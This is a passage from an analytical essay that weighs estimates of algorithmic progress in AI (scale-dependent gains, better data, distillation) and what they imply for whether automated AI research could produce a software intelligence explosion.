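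They report a gap of 6.5x between their total and the earlier estimate, but the two figures cover different periods. Their 3,360x covers 2012 to 2023, while the 22,000x from Ho and colleagues covers 2014 to 2023. Extending Ho and colleagues' rate to eleven years gives about 200,000x, which widens the gap to 60x. In log terms, the experiments then account for about two-thirds of the gain instead of four-fifths. This adjustment may be too harsh, because a generic LSTM from 2012 would also have been a reasonable baseline in 2014.

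The bigger weakness is that reaching 2023 compute budgets requires extending the fitted lines about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM results, which stop below $10^{17}$ FLOP. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight GPUs. Even with the lines fixed to the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP, making the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger changes the total to 485x or 35,860x. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better LSTM tuning might narrow the gap.

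Some evidence suggests that scale matters even more. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of the network's parameters for each token, as a fixed gain of at most 2x. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies with higher estimates, one of 7x at $10^{22}$ FLOP and the other of 20x at $10^{20}$ FLOP. Both studies find that the gain grows with compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a separate literature review and some small tests, which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

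Forethought also estimates that if compute had stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months between 2017 and 2025, instead of every 7. This estimate uses the numbers in the first version of the Gundlach paper. Nearly all of the progress that remains at constant scale comes from the switch to transformers.

### The same models can show fast progress or none

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the reference algorithm, the older method against which researchers calculate the gain. Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts transformer each year with the same method but about 3.5 times the previous year's compute, and the first model performs as well as an LSTM with 1,000 times its compute. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates imply that the advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year (using the exponents above),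 so the next year's model would match an LSTM with about 1,630 times its compute. Both models have the same 2x advantage over ordinary dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token. The measured rate of progress is therefore 63% a year against LSTMs and zero against dense transformers.

It is less clear that this explains the eight-month figure. A commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that the dataset used by Ho and colleagues includes models of many sizes from the same years. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, a regression should attribute the improvement to compute rather than algorithmic progress. This is right in principle, but compute and date rise together in the data, and the preferred equation gives LSTMs and transformers the same exponents, so it cannot directly represent a transformer advantage that grows with scale.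 Some of that growth could easily end up in the time trend.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has the same limitation. There was too little data to test whether progress depends on scale, so the paper assumes it doesn't.

Ho thinks scale dependence is important but doubts that it explains all of the measured gain. Capabilities improved between early 2025 and early 2026 without much growth in training compute. Scale dependence works through growing compute, so it can't explain that improvement, though better data can.

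### Better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that forecasters should treat data as a separate cause of progress alongside compute and algorithms. The main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to data. Llama 2's training data was mostly random web pages, while Qwen3's included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions similar to those in the benchmarks. Developers also spend heavily on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

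The comparison doesn't isolate data quality, because Qwen3's training set was also much larger. Beren admits to presenting no detailed evidence and proposes testing where the gains come from by training an old and a new recipe on both old and new data, with the same compute.

Gundlach and colleagues didn't test datasets, but they cite a September 2026 experiment that closely follows this design. The experimenters paired a published model recipe (architecture, optimizer and training settings) for each year from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained the combinations with up to $10^{19}$ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, because they couldn't compare loss fairly between models trained on different data.

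At $10^{19}$ FLOP, better data gave a gain of 12.0x and better recipes 3.7x, so about two-thirds of the progress in log terms came from data. The newest recipe and dataset together improved on the oldest pair by 1.57x a year, equivalent to a halving time of about 18 months. This compounds to 15x over six years, well short of the 44x expected if the two separate gains multiplied. The experimenters describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, but effects that add in benchmark points don't necessarily multiply in compute.

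This result is compatible with the dominance of the transformer in the Gundlach analysis. All the recipes from 2019 onward are transformers, and the experimenters found the best balance of model size and data for each combination. The comparison therefore excludes both of the big scale-dependent gains and covers only better data and a series of small refinements.

Recipes probably matter more at larger scale than the experiment suggests. Many of the changes since 2019 keep large training runs stable or reduce the compute needed to process long inputs, but these changes help little at $10^{19}$ FLOP. Without them, developers might not have been able to use today's compute at all.

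Gains from better data, by contrast, may shrink as models grow. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, so careful filtering helps it a lot. A large training run needs more text than a strict filter leaves, and repeating the same text many times brings diminishing returns. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested this in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, using a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and five filtered versions of it. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results when compute was low, but the best results for models with at least 330 million parameters and enough training. Large models even benefited from extra documents with their words in random order.

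But real training runs are still far from the crossover. Mohri and colleagues predict that a full 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl could overtake one standard filtered version at about $10^{30}$ FLOP, hundreds or thousands of times more than developers use today. Their work also concerns removing bad text rather than creating good text. Neither experiment tested synthetic data or text written by paid experts, which are central to Beren's argument.

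Another reason not to apply the two-thirds share to the eight-month figure is that Ho and colleagues measured perplexity on fixed texts, while the data experiment used benchmarks. Training on practice questions can greatly raise a model's benchmark score without making it much better at predicting Wikipedia text. Data may therefore explain more of the fast recent estimates, which use benchmarks, than of the eight-month figure.

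### Distillation and synthetic data

Distillation can look like an efficiency gain because researchers typically count only the compute used to train the small model, not the larger model it learned from. DistilBERT, for example, shows up as a gain of more than 30x when BERT's training compute is left out. Synthetic data has the same effect when a larger model generates it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models for this reason, but researchers can't exclude models whose developers don't disclose that they used distillation.

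Ho considers distillation and synthetic data the strongest part of the case that the measured gain comes from data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of 10x a year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, which its architecture can't plausibly explain. But Ho isn't convinced that data explains the rest, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress.

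Byrnes separates the compute needed to train a model from the compute needed to run it. He estimates that better learning algorithms, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have raised training efficiency by less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. The cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen much faster, by about 3x a year, and he thinks distillation is the main reason.

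A commenter objected that distillation should help only once, when developers first adopt it. Byrnes replied that the large models keep improving, so the small models that learn from them improve too. One developer might distil an older model into one with 100 billion parameters, and another might later distil a better model into one with 40 billion that gets the same scores. The cost of running a model with those scores would have fallen by more than half with no change in the distillation method. By this reasoning, part of the fall in running costs is a delayed effect of bigger training runs.

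As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open-source project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a 600-fold reduction. He suggests this could combine 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from software tuned to the hardware and 8x from better data. Under this breakdown, training cost halved about every nine months while learning algorithms improved much more slowly. He chose the factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

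The distinction between data and algorithms depends partly on definitions. The commenter who raised the objection about distillation would also count synthetic data as algorithmic progress, because better algorithms produce it, and notes that practice problems for reinforcement learning were of little use until developers had a training method that could use them. For predicting what more research could achieve with the same chips, the label matters less than whether the improvement needs a larger model to supply the data or a larger training run to be effective.

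## What do these rates imply for a software intelligence explosion?

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates as AI systems improve AI software, while the stock of computing hardware stays roughly fixed. Better software lets the same chips do more research, but each further improvement takes more work because researchers find the easiest ones first. Whether an explosion happens depends on which of these effects is stronger.

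### The standard model

Eth and Davidson (2025) start *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers take two months and double software efficiency, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

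Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on. These times add up to eight months, at which point efficiency in the toy model becomes infinite. Real software would run into physical limits first. The threshold between the two cases is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

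The returns to software R&D, written $r$, put this in general terms: $r$ is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If $S$ is software efficiency, $K$ is all the research effort so far and $R$ is current effort, then

$$S = cK^{r}, \qquad \frac{dK}{dt} = R$$

where $c$ is a constant. While humans do the research, $R$ grows mainly because companies hire more people and buy more chips. If it has grown at a steady exponential rate for long enough, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, and efficiency grows $r$ times as fast. Dividing one growth rate by the other therefore gives an estimate of $r$:

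$$r = \frac{g_S}{g_R}$$

where $g_S$ and $g_R$ are the logarithmic growth rates of efficiency and research inputs.

Once AI systems do all the research on fixed hardware, $R$ is proportional to $S$, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers. The growth rate of efficiency is then

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = \frac{rR}{K} \propto S^{\,1-1/r}$$

As software improves, each doubling takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before, so growth speeds up if $r$ is above 1 and slows down if $r$ is below 1.

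Suppose research inputs grow 2.5x a year. Efficiency gains of 3x a year then give $r = \ln 3/\ln 2.5$, or about 1.2, while gains of 10x give about 2.5. The gain could be much smaller if we count only improvements that work equally well at every scale. Steve Byrnes's rough figure of 30% a year for better learning algorithms would put $r$ at about 0.3.

| Annual efficiency gain | $r$, with inputs growing 2.5x a year | Each doubling after automation, compared with the one before |
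|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 0.3 | 5.6 times as long |
| 1.9x | 0.7 | 35% longer |
| 2.5x | 1.0 | equally long |
| 3x | 1.2 | 11% shorter |
| 10x | 2.5 | 34% shorter |

Progress could be fast for a while even with $r$ below 1, because automation would add a huge amount of research labour at the start. Eth and Davidson suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes one month. With $r$ at 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about 32-fold in ten months. With $r$ at 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

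### How forecasters use the measured rates

Eth and Davidson use the eight-month figure mainly to set the current speed of progress. They consider it conservative because it leaves out post-training. They also cite an estimate that the cost of running a model of fixed quality halves about every four months, which they consider too aggressive because it includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They choose a value between the two, assuming that training and running efficiency both double every six months.

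Eth and Davidson's estimate of $r$ comes mostly from other fields. The best data are from image recognition, where Epoch AI compared efficiency with the number of people publishing in the field and got a median of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates elsewhere run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson think post-training and new capabilities could each raise $r$ by up to 2x, so their best guess is 1 to 4. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2, because hardware was growing over the period these data cover and would not grow in a software intelligence explosion. They put the chance of an explosion at 30-60% if hardware stays constant and nobody intervenes.

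In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden turn the same approach into a quantitative forecast. They start from the image-recognition value and adjust it step by step:

| Adjustment | $r$ afterwards |
|---|---|
| Image-recognition estimate | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI systems more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training | 4 |
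| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new algorithms from reaching larger hardware scales | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Because every step involves judgement, they use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which implies a chance of about 60% that progress accelerates after automation. They combine this with an initial speed-up of 2x to 32x and room for software to improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. In about 60% of their simulations, more than three years of AI progress fit into one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years do. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace from compute and software together. They attribute half of that pace to software, so three years of progress in one year requires six years' worth of software progress.

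Their model also accelerates more gently than the simple one above, because doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the pace of research. When $r$ is 3, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before under their median assumptions, compared with 63% in the simple model.

AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, relies more on estimates of how long human researchers would need to reach each milestone than on estimates of $r$. For an update of its forecasts, co-author Eli Lifland combined published estimates into a rate of software progress of about 4x a year, then raised it to 6.3x because some algorithms bring larger gains at larger scales. The increase makes sense when training compute is growing, but if hardware is fixed, this scale dependence is a reason to lower the rate.

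### Does scale dependence lower r?

Anson Ho's February 2026 essay for Epoch AI identifies two errors in earlier estimates of $r$, one that makes them too low and one that makes them too high. The estimates for language models assume software progress of 3x a year, but Ho now thinks it is closer to 10x. He expects this correction to raise $r$ several-fold, although in the formula above it only about doubles $r$. The correction also assumes that the faster rate applies to the same years as the data on research inputs, and Ho concedes that progress may have sped up only recently.

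The second error is that the estimates credit researchers with gains that came from training old inventions, such as the transformer, on more compute. These gains would mostly stop if compute stopped growing. Ho leans towards compute being a strong bottleneck. He considers an explosion less likely than he did before looking into the question, but doesn't rule it out. AI researchers might find improvements that work well at existing scales, and the bottleneck may matter less for progress that comes from better data. He puts the chance of software improving by five orders of magnitude in a year at about 15%.

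Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees on the direction of the bias but thinks it is small, based on his guess about how AI companies measure their own progress. In his hypothetical example, a company trains its best model with $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2025 and, using better algorithms, with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed $10^{26}$ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the company reports a gain of $10^{26}/(3 \times 10^{25})$, or about 3x.

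In a software intelligence explosion, the company couldn't have tripled its training compute. The right test is to train a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and the old $10^{25}$ FLOP, then estimate how much compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match it. If they would need $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the gain is 2.5x. The correction is small because only one year's growth in compute separates the two original models. A comparison between a new model and one from ten years ago would include a decade of such growth.

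Even a small correction could matter, though. If research inputs grow 2.5x a year, the correction in this example lowers $r$ from about 1.3 to exactly 1, and progress no longer accelerates. If companies gain 10x a year, as rumoured, a proportionate correction would lower $r$ from 2.5 to 1.9, still well above the threshold of 1.

Davidson's argument also applies only to figures that companies calculate in this way, which they haven't published. It doesn't apply to the eight-month figure, which comes from fitting one trend to eleven years of models. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026), Davidson wrote that algorithmic progress might be half as fast with constant training compute. This would halve $r$ and "could very plausibly block" an explosion. Forethought's notes on scale dependence report a reduction of about half with compute held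 fixed over eight years.

The 2025 forecast already includes a cut of nearly this size. Davidson and Houlden lowered $r$ from 3 to 1.7 because researchers with fixed hardware can't look for algorithms that only work at new scales. They based the size of the cut on the gap between the 16-month and 9-month halving times for image recognition, but that gap may have nothing to do with scale. A cut for scale dependence seems justified, but we can't tell from these data how large it should be.

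Testing new algorithms at the old compute level also can't show whether researchers would have found them without more compute. According to the notes from Forethought, scale-dependent algorithms are easier to discover at large scale, where their advantage over a well-tuned older method is obvious. This would slow down AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips. But the notes also suggest that progress could be faster if an explosion began after a large increase in compute, because AI researchers might find many algorithms that nobody could have tested before.

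### Research inputs and steady growth

The denominator of $r$ is at least as uncertain as the numerator. In a 2025 review of the evidence, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill point out that counting only papers on language misses ideas from other fields. Transformers, for example, use residual connections, which came largely from image recognition. Counting only the staff and compute of AI companies leaves out academic research. Academic inputs have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise $r$.

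The choice of how to measure research inputs can decide the result. Lifland guesses that the number of researchers at leading companies, adjusted for quality, grew about 50% a year. With efficiency gains of 3x a year, this gives an $r$ of 2.7. Ho and Whitfill instead combine OpenAI's staff, which grew about 2.3x a year, with its spending on compute, which grew about 3.7x. They give compute two-thirds of the weight, so total inputs grew 3.2x a year. The same efficiency gains then give an $r$ slightly below 1.

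Dividing one growth rate by the other also assumes that both have been steady. If hiring has recently sped up, cumulative effort lags behind current effort, and $r$ looks lower than it is. But $r$ could look higher than it is if AI systems already do some of the research, as METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests. The AI systems' work speeds up progress but isn't included in a count of employees, so some of the progress credited to human effort would be due to AI.

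### Compute for experiments

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and in a software intelligence explosion the supply of compute would stay fixed while research labour grew enormously. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and better researchers could choose and design experiments more carefully. But some ideas may need testing near the scale of the largest models. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

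The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace another. When $\sigma$ is above 1, abundant labour can make up for scarce compute, and an $r$ above 1 is enough for an explosion. When $\sigma$ is 1, only labour's share of the return counts. Ho and Whitfill estimate this share at about a third, which would reduce their $r$ from slightly below 1 to about 0.3. Even with efficiency gains of 10x a year, $r$ would be only about 0.7.

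When $\sigma$ is below 1, limited compute eventually caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion then requires each improvement to make the next one easier to find, in which case even a fixed number of human researchers could set one off. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider this condition fairly implausible.

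Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate $\sigma$ from how AI companies responded to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If companies can easily substitute compute for researchers, they should have shifted strongly towards compute. Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

In the baseline version, $\sigma$ is 2.58, so labour can replace compute fairly easily. The other version assumes that what matters is the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models, which need more compute as those models grow. Its $\sigma$ is −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a $\sigma$ of zero would mean labour cannot replace such experiments at all.

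Neither result is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This made the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The baseline is doubtful because controlling for training compute completely changes the result, which shouldn't happen if the baseline is correct.

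The 2025 forecast by Davidson and Houlden sets $\sigma$ to 1 but cuts $r$ only from 4 to 3 to account for experiment compute not growing. They reason that near-frontier experiments matter most, and that companies haven't been able to run more of these because their largest models grew along with their compute. A cut of two-thirds, in line with Ho and Whitfill's labour share, would have made the final value of $r$ about 0.5 instead of 1.2. Whether progress accelerates in their median case therefore depends largely on the size of this adjustment.

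More recent theoretical work leaves the question open. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats shortages of human labour, experiment compute, inference compute and training compute as separate ways the feedback loop could weaken. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI takes over more research tasks as it becomes more capable, but leaves bottlenecks in training and experiment compute to future work.

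Ho and Whitfill conclude that further statistical analysis of the existing data would add little, and they call for experiments. One proposal is to give researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and measure how much they discover. Other experiments would test how well algorithms developed in small training runs work in large ones, and how much progress comes from data. They warn that the most informative tests might need as much compute as training a leading model, and few organisations have that much.

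### Training time and data

New AI systems also take time to train. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that efficiency can't become infinite in finite time if every cycle of improvement takes equally long, no matter how fast the improvements grow. Eth and Davidson think companies could shorten the cycles by using part of each efficiency gain to train faster. If the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. But efficiency used to shorten training can't also be used to make the next system more capable, so progress accelerates less.

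Data could be another bottleneck, especially if better data accounts for much of the measured progress. In the September 2026 article for Forethought, Davidson argues that the amount of data is not a serious problem, because better software reduces the need for data as well as compute, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. Improving the quality of data is harder. So far, developers have mostly done this by filtering out bad text and paying experts to record what they know. Once AI systems are better than the experts, they have to produce better examples themselves, which uses scarce compute.

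AI systems would also lose the benefit of human writing about their own field. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs. If an AI system invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and current models learn poorly from a handful of documents. Davidson expects developers to overcome this with synthetic data and more efficient learning methods, but he expects it to slow progress somewhat.

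He argues that these problems would delay an explosion without stopping it, because they make every step harder by about the same amount. If successive steps that would have taken 8, 6 and 4.5 months each take 50% longer, they take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and progress still accelerates. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

The argument depends on the handicap staying constant. Reinforcement learning can already produce better-than-human data where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and much of programming. Judgments about which research directions are promising are harder to check, and might become even harder to check as the research moves further beyond human understanding. If the handicap grew by a third with each step, the three steps would take equally long and progress would not accelerate.
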